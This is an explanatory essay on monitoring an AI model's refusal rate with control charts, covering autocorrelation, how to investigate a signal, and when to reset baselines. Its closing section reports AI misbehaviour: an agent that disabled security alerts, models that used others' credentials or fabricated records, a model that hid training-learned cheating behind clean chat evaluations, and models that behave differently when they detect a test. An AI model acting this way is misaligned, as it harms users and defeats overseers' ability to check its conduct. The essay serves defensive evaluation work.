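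The evidence supports dropping the moving-range chart, or at least its alarm, for monitoring. Zwetsloot and colleagues call the chart unnecessary. JMP's *Individual and Moving Range Chart* describes the accepted practice as watching only the individuals chart unless most of the moving ranges are out of control.

### When spread alone matters

A refusal rate can become more variable without changing its average. The service would then answer about as many harmful requests over a month as before, but a safety team should still care about the added variability in at least two situations.

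A wider spread matters, for example, when a promise applies to every day's reading. If the mean stays at 94.75 percent and sigma doubles from 0.89 to 1.77 points, the share of readings below 92 percent rises from about one in a thousand to 6 percent. The cause is probably something that affects many requests together, such as a provider switching between two versions of the model or a judge that is stricter on some days than on others. More randomness on individual requests probably isn't the cause, because with this average and independent answers, sigma can't exceed the binomial figure of 1.58 points.

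An update can also make retrying after a refusal more effective without changing the daily average refusal rate. Suppose the model used to answer 4 of the 200 test requests every time and 13 half the time, and an update makes it answer each of the 200 with a probability of 5.25 percent. The average refusal rate is still 94.75 percent, but sigma rises from 0.90 to 1.58 points. Someone who sent every request ten times would have got answers to about 17 of them before the update and about 83 after it.

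The individuals chart would detect the second change in about eleven days, since the wider spread pushes readings past both limits. The labels for individual requests would show it the next morning, because the model would be answering requests it had refused every day for weeks. Any team worried about spread should check those labels before adding a second chart.

A fall in spread can matter too. If a server returns stored copies of old answers, the moving ranges drop to zero and the test no longer measures the current model. The conventional chart can't signal this because its lower limit is zero. Radson and Alwan showed in 1995 that a properly calculated lower limit can detect reduced variation, but Trip and Wieringa warn that rounding makes equal readings much more common than expected in theory. With 13 coin-flip requests, two successive readings of the worked test are equal 15 percent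 of the time, but the probability of five equal readings in a row is only about one in a thousand.

### Reading rules

1. Before fixing the limits, check every baseline moving range that exceeds 3.267 times the average. Reread the answers and labels from both days. If one day was faulty, leave out both of the moving ranges it affects.

2. During monitoring, let the individuals chart and an EWMA or CUSUM chart raise the alarms. If a moving range exceeds its limit while both readings are inside theirs, make a note and wait for the next reading.

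3. Treat two large moving ranges in a row as one event. If the reading has returned to its old level, look for a fault on the day in between. If the second moving range is small and the reading has stayed low, suspect a lasting change, even though the moving-range chart has gone quiet.

4. Switch off all run and trend rules for moving ranges.

5. After five identical readings, compare the answers themselves with the previous day's. Identical wording throughout points to stored replies.

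6. If a contract or regulator requires an alarm for spread, put the limit on moving ranges at 4.57 sigma and the limits on readings at 3.1 sigma. In the worked example, a moving range of 4.5 points or more would then be a signal. This keeps false alarms at about one a year, but a one-sigma drop takes 55 days to detect on these two charts instead of 44.

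## When one reading depends on the last

Michel Baudin's blog calls the correlation between neighbouring moving ranges "self-inflicted". It exists even when the readings are independent. A different problem, autocorrelation, arises when the readings themselves are related, so that a low refusal rate today makes a low one tomorrow more likely. The limits of an individuals chart come from the differences between neighbouring readings. If neighbours resemble each other, those differences understate how much the refusal rate usually varies.

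### How readings could carry over

The causes below are inferences from how such tests work, and the figures are calculations, not measurements of real services.

The simplest case is a server that reuses stored answers. If it returns yesterday's answers to a random half of the test requests and generates new answers to the rest, the correlation between one reading and the next, r, is 0.5. Overlapping samples also make readings correlated. A team that scores real conversations instead of a fixed test may draw each day's sample from the past week's traffic. If 30 percent of the conversations in one sample also appear in the next, r is about 0.3.

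Rolling averages are worse if a team plots them as single readings. Two consecutive seven-day averages share six of their seven days, so r is 6/7, or 0.86, even when the daily readings are independent. An individuals chart of these averages would have about one point in four outside its limits even if the model had not changed.

Users' habits can produce a weekly cycle in live traffic, but not in a fixed test. If weekend readings differ from weekday readings by a fixed amount and nothing else varies, r is only 0.3, but readings seven days apart match exactly. Quality America's *struggling with independence* describes a factory machine whose six heads produce correlation between every sixth measurement. A test that rotated among six servers could do the same, so longer intervals are worth checking too.

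Serving conditions that last for days, such as a temporary change in numerical precision, matter more for large tests than for small ones. Suppose these conditions shift the refusal rate with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and each day's effect has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous day's. With 200 requests, the randomness in the model's answers hides most of this, and r is 0.19. With 5,000 requests, r is 0.71. Similarly, SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* reports that as manufacturers automated their measurements and sampled more often, they could see autocorrelation that they had previously missed.

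### What autocorrelation does to the limits

The difference between two readings with standard deviation sigma and correlation r has a variance of 2 sigma² × (1 − r). For normal readings, it follows that

average moving range = 1.128 sigma × √(1 − r).

The usual multiplier of 2.66 then puts the limits at 3 × √(1 − r) sigma from the mean instead of 3 sigma, where r is the correlation between neighbouring readings. Correlations at longer intervals don't affect this result, which Zalewski (1995), in *Methods for Monitoring Process Control and Capability in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, credits to Maragah and Woodall. The table applies it to the worked example, with a mean of 94.75 percent and a true sigma of 0.89 percentage points.

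| r | Limits, in sigma | Lower limit in the example (%) | Readings outside the limits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.67 | 91.5 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 92.1 | 1 in 370 |
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 92.4 | 1 in 137 |
| 0.4 | 2.32 | 92.7 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 92.9 | 1 in 29 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 93.6 | 1 in 6 |

When r is positive, the false alarms also cluster, because one very low reading makes another more likely. At r = 0.5, the average wait for the first false alarm is therefore closer to 35 readings than 29.

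Negative correlation has the opposite effect. At r = −0.5, the chart takes an average of about three weeks, instead of six days, to detect a two-sigma drop. The earlier example of a provider that serves a stricter model on odd days is an extreme case, with an r of −0.77 and an upper limit above 100 percent.

Correlation between readings affects rules and charts that combine several readings more than it affects the individuals chart. At r = 0.5, an unchanged model produces eight readings in a row on the same side of its mean about every 45 days, compared with every 255 days when readings are independent. Better limits can't fix this, because the rule doesn't use them. Alwan, Champ and Maragah simulated the problem for limits based on moving ranges and on the standard deviation in *Study of average run lengths for supplementary runs rules*.

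Positive autocorrelation makes an EWMA chart's estimate of sigma too low. The chart's narrow limits also assume that the noise in successive readings mostly cancels out, and it doesn't when low readings tend to follow low readings. With the weight of 0.2 used earlier, the average is outside its three-sigma limits on 2.2 percent of days at r = 0.2 and on one day in six at r = 0.5. A team that relies on an EWMA or CUSUM chart to catch small drops therefore needs to check for autocorrelation even when r seems too small to matter on the individuals chart.

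### Does moderate autocorrelation matter?

In *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*, Maragah and Woodall simulated short autocorrelated series and calculated control limits from the moving ranges. Positive correlation between neighbouring readings increased the number of false alarms, while negative correlation could make the limits so wide that the chart missed significant shifts.

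This problem can be severe in real data. When SigmaXL plotted a well-known series of chemical concentrations on an individuals chart, 17 points fell outside the limits. An independent, normally distributed series would need about 6,300 readings to produce that many by chance.

Alwan and Roberts (1995), in *The Problem of Misplaced Control Limits*, examined 235 quality control applications and concluded that violations of the charts' assumptions were common. They counted violations of any assumption, so their conclusion doesn't show how often r is large enough to matter.

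Wheeler thinks the lack of independence between readings matters little. In *Myths About Shewhart's Charts*, he writes that all production data have some autocorrelation and that control charts had worked with such data for more than 60 years. He adds that Shewhart charted autocorrelated data early in his first book, and that the engineers found causes, removed them and improved the process. This is good evidence that the chart can find real causes in autocorrelated data, but it doesn't show how often engineers looked for a cause and found none. According to SAS's *Strategies for Handling Autocorrelation*, Wheeler argued in 1991 that autocorrelation contaminates the limits only when it is excessive, "say 0.80 or larger".

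That threshold is hard to reconcile with Wheeler's own standard for false alarms. *Some Hazardous Ideas* (Baudin, 2026) quotes him as writing that three-sigma limits always keep the probability of a false alarm below 2 percent. When readings are normally distributed and the limits come from moving ranges, that probability passes 2 percent at about r = 0.40 and reaches 18 percent at r = 0.80.

Baudin also objects to the 2 percent false alarm rate, though he would accept it if there were ten real alarms for every false one. A daily chart at r = 0.40 has about seven false alarms a year, so it would need more than seventy real ones to meet his condition, and few models change that often.

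Wheeler is right about the individuals chart up to an r of about 0.2, because false alarms are then about as frequent as when a team adds the run-of-eight rule to a chart of independent readings, a rate many teams accept. Above 0.4, his critics are right. Between 0.2 and 0.4, who is right depends on how much work each investigation takes.

### Estimating r from a short baseline

We estimate r by multiplying each reading's deviation from the mean by the next reading's deviation, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations. For the twenty baseline days of the worked example, this gives 2.94/16.25, or 0.18.

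An estimate of r from twenty readings is very imprecise. If the readings are independent, its standard error is about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 readings and 0.18 for 30. The estimate also tends to be too low when the true r is positive, because the mean is estimated from the same readings. If the true r is 0.5, the average estimate is about 0.35 from 20 readings and 0.40 from 30.

The estimate of 0.18 in the example is therefore compatible with a true r anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. If r is −0.2, the chart would almost never give a false alarm, but if r is 0.7, it would give one every ten days. The usual test for autocorrelation doesn't help much either. With 20 readings, an estimate has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, and a true r of 0.5 would produce a significant estimate only about a third of the time. With 30 readings, it would produce one about 60 percent of the time.

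*Autocorrelated Data* (Wheeler, 2017) introduces the subject with ten viscosity readings from a distillation column. The formula above gives an r of about −0.07 for these readings, but the standard error is about 0.3, so they could easily have come from a process with an r of 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100 readings, or more than three months of daily tests.

Knowing how the test works is more useful than estimating r from a month of readings. A team that plots seven-day averages, for example, already knows that r is at least roughly 0.86.

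### Removing the cause or spacing out the runs

William Woodall and Frederick Faltin, whose guidelines SigmaXL reproduces, advise first trying to remove the source of the autocorrelation. This is often easy for a safety test. The team can plot daily results instead of rolling averages, draw samples that don't overlap, and ask the provider to turn off stored answers for test traffic. If the readings follow a weekly cycle, the team can subtract each weekday's average from that day's reading, once it has enough weeks of data to estimate all seven averages.

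The labels for individual requests help identify stored answers. If half the answers are copies, the sigma estimated from the moving ranges in the worked example would be about 0.63, while the estimate from the labels would still be about 0.9, because copies don't change how often the model refuses each request in the long run. Comparing the wording of consecutive days' answers would confirm that some are copies.

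When the team can't remove the cause of the autocorrelation, it can test less often. Quality America's *when to use an autocorrelation chart* suggests this for autocorrelation that is significant only between readings close together. In the simplest model, each day's deviation from the mean is r times the previous day's plus independent noise, so readings k days apart have a correlation of r^k. If r is 0.5, testing every third day instead of daily reduces the correlation between consecutive readings from 0.5 to 0.125.

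Testing less often slows detection. With a test every third day, a two-sigma drop takes about 18 days to detect on average, compared with about nine days for a daily chart with its limits at a true three sigma, even at r = 0.5. If the team can correct the limits, that is better than discarding two readings out of three, though discarding readings makes sense for a test that runs every hour. Wheeler also warns against sampling so often, or so rarely, that the moving ranges don't capture the routine variation.

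Another option is to chart weekly averages. At r = 0.5, successive averages have a correlation of only 0.12. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that such aggregation reduces both noise and autocorrelation, but they advise against aggregating too much because that loses information. A chart of weekly averages can also signal only once a week.

### Widening the limits

Two common approaches to autocorrelated data are to adjust the limits for the original readings or to fit a time-series model and chart its errors (Weiß, 2017). Adjusting the limits is simple if r is known. Dividing 2.66 by √(1 − r) restores them to three sigma, giving a multiplier of 3.76 at r = 0.5. QI Macros' *XmR Autocorrelated Chart* quotes Wheeler on changing the 2.66 to allow for autocorrelation, so he accepts some adjustment of this kind.

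A short baseline gives only a rough estimate of r. If the true value is 0.5 and the team uses the average estimate from 20 readings, 0.35, the limits are at 2.6 sigma and one reading in 117 is a false alarm. That is much better than one in 29 but still three times the intended rate. In the worked example, using the estimate of 0.18 would move the lower limit from 92.1 to 91.8 percent, and day 25's reading of 91.5 percent would still be a signal. If r were really 0.7, the lower limit should be 89.9 percent, and day 25 would not be a signal.

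Using the standard deviation of the readings gives nearly the same correction without an estimate of r. With 20 readings and r = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 6 percent too low on average, compared with 29 percent for the moving-range estimate. But limits based on the standard deviation or widened for autocorrelation can hide a lasting change in the baseline.

### Charting forecast errors

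The other approach is to predict each reading from earlier ones and chart the errors. In the simplest model the forecast is

mean + r × (yesterday's reading − mean).

If the model is right, its forecast errors are independent and have a standard deviation of sigma × √(1 − r²), so an ordinary chart works for them. According to Zalewski, Alwan and Roberts proposed this method in 1988 and suggested plotting the forecasts on a second chart to show the current level of the process.

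The weakness is that the forecast soon adapts to a lasting drop. The first day's error shows the whole drop, but from the second day the forecast includes part of it, so the errors show only a fraction 1 − r of the drop. Zalewski calls the time before the forecast adapts a "window of opportunity".

At r = 0.5, a sudden two-sigma drop has a 25 percent chance of causing a signal on the first day and about a 3 percent chance on each later day. The average wait is 24 days, compared with nine for an individuals chart with correct limits. At r = 0.9, the forecast errors are so small compared with the drop that the chart detects it on the first day 94 percent of the time. The method therefore suits processes with very strong autocorrelation and sudden changes. Zalewski cites a 1992 comparison by Wardell, Moskowitz and Plante, who found that an EWMA chart detected shifts better than a forecast-error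 chart or an ordinary one for a large range of autocorrelated processes.

Forecast-error charts also need more data. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend fitting the forecasting model on the first part of the baseline and setting limits from its errors on the second. Splitting twenty readings evenly would leave ten for each part, which is too few to fit the model or set the limits.

### When the wandering is the change

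All the corrections treat the wandering as normal variation, but it may be the change the team is looking for. In the earlier example of an altered baseline, the provider replaced the model after day 10 and the refusal rate fell by 4 points. The estimate of r for those twenty readings is 0.77, even though the only link between neighbouring days is that most pairs used the same version of the model.

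A team that treated the 0.77 correlation as real dependence between readings would widen the limits from 89.95 and 95.55 percent to 86.9 and 98.6 percent. All twenty readings would then fall inside the limits, and the three signals that had revealed the drop would disappear. A forecast-error chart would also miss the drop, because its error on the day of the change would be 2.0 points, well within its limits of 4.2 points either side of zero.

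Wheeler regards autocorrelation itself as a sign that a process is changing. He said so in 2010 to a reader whose chemical measurements kept swinging outside their limits. The reader already knew that the swings came from unpredictable changes in production schedules and raw materials, which the plant could not control. The signals were accurate but useless to this reader, and that is the strongest argument for widening limits.

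The SAS example shows the opposite danger, that a chart can miss a real change. SAS analysed 100 autocorrelated readings modelled on a published chemical series, charted the forecast errors from two models, and concluded both times that the process was in control. In one of the models, each new forecast moves 85 percent of the way from the old forecast to the latest reading, so the model has no fixed level to return to. If a refusal rate fell by 0.1 points a day, the forecast would follow about 0.12 points behind, and the rate could lose 10 points in 100 days and still be judged in control.

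Engineers in some industries adjust the process after every reading, as a thermostat does. A provider could likewise tune a safety filter daily to hold the refusal rate at 94.75 percent. But Zalewski warns that frequent adjustments can mask an important cause. The refusal rate might then stay steady while the model behind the filter kept getting worse.

An analyst can't tell from the readings alone whether a wandering series is normal, but often can by also checking the labels and dates. If the provider has replaced the model, particular requests change from refused to answered and stay that way, whereas they change back if the cause is a serving condition that comes and goes. Plotting readings against their dates also helps. Baudin describes factory measurements that shifted visibly each time production restarted after a gap of several weeks. A chart ordered by part number would have hidden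 those gaps.

Until the team has such evidence, keeping the narrower limits on the individuals chart and accepting the extra alarms is safer. If the refusal rate stays one point low, a service with 100,000 harmful requests a day answers 10,000 more of them over ten days, whether or not the rate later recovers. Widening the limits makes sense once several investigations have found the same recurring cause and nobody can remove it.

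## Acting on a signal and resetting the baseline

A team should agree on how to respond to a signal before the first one arrives. Zwetsloot and colleagues call this agreement an out-of-control action plan. Depending on the process, the plan may be to stop and investigate or only to watch more closely. A company can rarely switch off a deployed model while engineers look for a cause, but waiting does harm too. On day 25 of the worked example, the refusal rate fell to 91.5 percent from its usual 94.75. If the drop is real, a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day gives about 3,250 extra harmful answers daily. The plan therefore needs a deadline, such as the end of the next day, after which the team acts even if nobody has found the cause. For the most serious harms, it may be better to restrict the model before investigating.

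### An order of investigation

The first step is to repeat the run on the same day. An unchanged model has less than a 0.2 percent chance of a second reading below the limit, so a second low reading practically rules out chance in the model's answers. A normal second reading is much weaker evidence that the model is unchanged. If the true rate has fallen by two sigma, to 93 percent, a single repeat has only a 16 percent chance of falling below the limit. The average of five repeats varies less, so its lower limit is 93.6 percent, and it would catch the same drop 93 percent of the time. The team should keep the original reading on the chart but leave it out of this average, because its low value prompted the repeats. The check should also include the next morning's run, because same-day repeats can't rule out a condition that lasts one day.

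The next step is to look for technical failures by counting the timeouts, empty replies and truncated replies, and by checking that the script sent all 200 requests with their usual wording. Failed calls can lower the reading only if the script counts them as answers, in which case six or seven would account for the drop on day 25. Resending the failed requests distinguishes a network fault from a change in the model.

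The next step is to have the current judge relabel the stored baseline answers and compare its labels with the old ones. The text is the same, so a different refusal rate means the judge has changed. If the judge reverses 1.5 percent of its labels at random, as Kaplan's did, about 60 of the 4,000 baseline labels will flip. Most of these flips cancel out, leaving a typical error of 0.2 percentage points in the refusal rate, so a change of three points would be unmistakable. With only one day's 200 answers, the typical error is 0.9 points.

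Even when the labels match, the judge may still mislabel a new style of refusal, so someone should read the 17 answers from day 25, which takes a few minutes.

Comparing the labels request by request shows where the extra answers came from. Suppose the records look like this:

| Record over the baseline | Requests | Usual answers per run | Answers on day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 4 | 4 | 4 |
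| Sometimes answered | 13 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Never answered | 183 | 0 | 6 |

The borderline requests produced about the usual number of answers, and the whole excess comes from six requests that the model had refused on all twenty baseline days. One such answer could be chance. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of 35 requests on a given day, it would refuse about four of them on all twenty baseline days, and afterwards it would answer one of those four about every two or three days. Six in one run is far too many to be chance. If all six requests are about the same subject, somebody has probably changed a rule for that subject. Kaplan cites Wang's finding that paired comparisons like this one can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

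The team should now check whether the model's name, snapshot date, standing instructions, temperature, token allowance or reasoning setting has changed. In Kaplan's experiments, the reasoning setting could hide a change almost entirely. If a CUSUM chart gave the signal, the shift probably began soon after the sum was last at zero, which narrows the search through release notes. If restoring an old setting brings the reading back, the company's own change caused the drop. If the provider still offers an older dated snapshot, the team can run both versions on the same day with the same judge, which rules out the test, the judge and the date as explanations for any difference between them.

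If the drop remains after all these checks, the company should treat the model as changed, even if the provider has announced nothing. It can return to an older version, add a filter for the affected subject, or send the provider the six requests. If the repeats are normal and nothing else turns up, the company should log the drop as "unexplained", since a small real shift would often leave the same record.

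### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) documents an investigation of this kind from symptom to cause. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual grumbling. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation, which found three faults in the systems that serve the models:

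| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix released from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Servers sometimes favoured improbable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Change withdrawn on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Change withdrawn on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

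The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. User reports also conflicted because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

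The token fault's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared and added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been masking. Whether the bug appeared depended on what the servers had computed just before and on whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so one clean repeat would have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

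Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks throughout, but says these missed the faults for several reasons. Its evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not spoil the final answer that a benchmark scores. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors such as the misrouting, which a test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect.

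A daily control chart might not have done better. When 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, fewer than two requests in a 200-request test would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had given a harmful answer to every misrouted request it would normally have refused, the refusal rate would have fallen by only 0.76 points. The fault stayed at this level for 24 days. The individuals chart in the worked example would have taken about two months to detect such a drop, and a CUSUM chart about two weeks. If only one in ten of those misrouted requests had received a harmful answer, the individuals chart would have missed the drop nine times out of ten, even in the worst hour. Anthropic's account covers answer quality but gives no refusal rates, so it is unclear whether any safety reading moved.

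Comparing platforms would have helped more. Customers could also reach Claude through Amazon and Google, where misrouting never exceeded 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests and the other two faults did not occur. If a model does worse on one platform than on another, the cause is more likely to be the servers than the model's parameters. A dated list of every deployment, including routine ones, would have helped too, because each fault began or grew with a deployment.

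After the repairs of 2 and 4 September, user reports led Anthropic to further problems with Opus 3, which it added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the token fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too. A monitoring team should likewise keep an investigation open until the readings return to their old level, and it can undo a suspect change without waiting for proof.

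### When to compute new limits

Control limits describe one model, one set of requests and one judge. When someone deliberately changes any of these, the old limits no longer apply.

An announced model version needs a new baseline, but setting one does not show that the version is acceptable. If the new version refuses 92 percent of harmful requests with the usual spread, the new limits will be 89.3 and 94.7 percent, and the chart will not signal even though the model answers 16 harmful requests in each run instead of 10 or 11. The company should compare the new level with the old one and with its safety threshold before it starts the new chart.

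A new judge causes less delay, because the company can have it relabel the stored baseline answers and compute new limits the same day. Replacing the requests takes longer. Drawing 200 new requests from the same pool typically moves the average by nearly two points even though the model is the same, so the company should run the old and new sets side by side for about twenty days. If it only needs to remove a few outdated requests, it can recalculate all the past readings without them.

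An unannounced change can also justify new limits, once the investigation has confirmed it and the company has openly accepted the new level. If the team finds and repairs a fault, the old limits remain valid, and the team excludes only the faulty days from any later baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise caution even here, because removing valid readings biases the estimates. The team should exclude a day only if someone has found a cause, not just because the reading was low.

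Recomputing the limits because a signal is inconvenient can remove the signal without anyone learning anything about the model. Adding days 21 to 25 to the baseline would reduce the lower limit from 92.1 to 91.8 percent, and day 25 would still be a signal. But if the company waited for seven more days that averaged 92 percent with the usual spread, limits computed from all 32 days would be 91.2 and 96.6 percent, and day 25 would fall within them.

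To prevent this, the team can write down in advance which events require new limits, and keep the old chart, its signals and the reason for each reset. Zwetsloot and colleagues also recommend regularly comparing recent readings that didn't signal with the original baseline. They suggest keeping the limits if the difference is too small to matter in practice, and revising them if investigations keep tracing signals to ordinary variation. They admit that "regularly" still lacks a definition. If the team fixes the review dates in advance, perhaps once a quarter, it at least can't choose when to review based on the latest reading.

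If the provider replaces the model every two or three months and the baseline is reset each time, a twenty-day baseline takes up between a fifth and a third of each version's life. Self-starting charts shorten this wait by starting after a few readings and updating their estimates after every reading that gives no signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that these charts rely on strict assumptions, which can be impossible to verify, and that their performance depends on the earliest estimates.

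### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline uses the same stretch of past readings until someone resets it. A moving baseline uses the most recent readings, so its limits change every day. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two in a simulation of five AI agents that learned from one another.

Each agent was a language model with a database of remembered answers. The test had 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time, such as questions about the weather. The agents could learn most of the new answers only by asking each other. The chart plotted one number per step, which summarized how the group's answers had changed over time. With fixed limits computed from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the centre line and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only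 learning. It stayed mostly within the limits when they were computed from the previous 200 steps.

The learning was desirable, because agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20 percent accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than guessing. The fixed limits were therefore flagging agents for changes they were supposed to make. The simulation is less convincing as a model of live monitoring, because Helm and colleagues computed each step's summary from the whole series, including later steps. They also show that if a harmful change is slow enough, a moving baseline can shift along with it, so the chart doesn't flag it.

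A fixed baseline is better for a fixed refusal test. The right response to a request for help poisoning someone stays the same over time, so there is no legitimate change for the limits to track. A moving baseline suits scores from live conversations, whose subjects change with the news, though it makes sense to keep a fixed-baseline chart as well.

### What a quiet chart leaves open

A chart of refusals doesn't measure harms that the test doesn't cover. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI usually builds a fixed test after it has identified a failure, so these tests are good at catching known problems when they return. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. No list of harmful requests would have included that instruction. OpenAI therefore also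 gives auditing agents a lot of compute to search for new failures, and they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones.

Good behaviour in chat may not carry over to other work either. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat evaluations look fine, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, and a refusal chart would not have shown the problem.

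A chart can also miss small shifts. After a one-sigma drop, the individuals chart has a 63 percent chance of giving no signal for the next twenty days. Kaplan recommends that anyone who reports no change should state how large a change could have gone undetected. In the worked example, the difference between two twenty-day averages has a margin of error of about 0.55 points either way. If the averages are equal, the company can say that the refusal rate has probably not fallen by more than about half a point. In the large service, a half-point drop would still mean 500 more harmful answers a day.

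The hardest limitation to check is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, calls this an important limitation in its work on models that sabotage their tasks, because it may make the results unreliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Both are mainly about monitoring agents as they work, but the problem also affects tests.

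Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to take forbidden shortcuts. Adding one line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the share only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, as it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment.

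OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61 percent of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23 percent when they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they then treated the warnings themselves as suspect. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but a gap in this unexpected direction is a good reason not to assume that test scores always overstate how well a model behaves in real use.

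Other results suggest a smaller effect. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't mention it. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the rest, though he could not rule out an influence. Developers could do more to resolve this question. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

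A constant gap between tests and real use does limited damage to a control chart, because it shifts every reading by the same amount. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. But the gap will probably change when a new version is better at spotting tests. The reading could then move even though the model treats customers the same as before, or stay level while it treats them worse. So after each new version, the company should compare the test with a sample of real harmful requests, as far as its privacy rules allow, and have a person read the model's replies to both.
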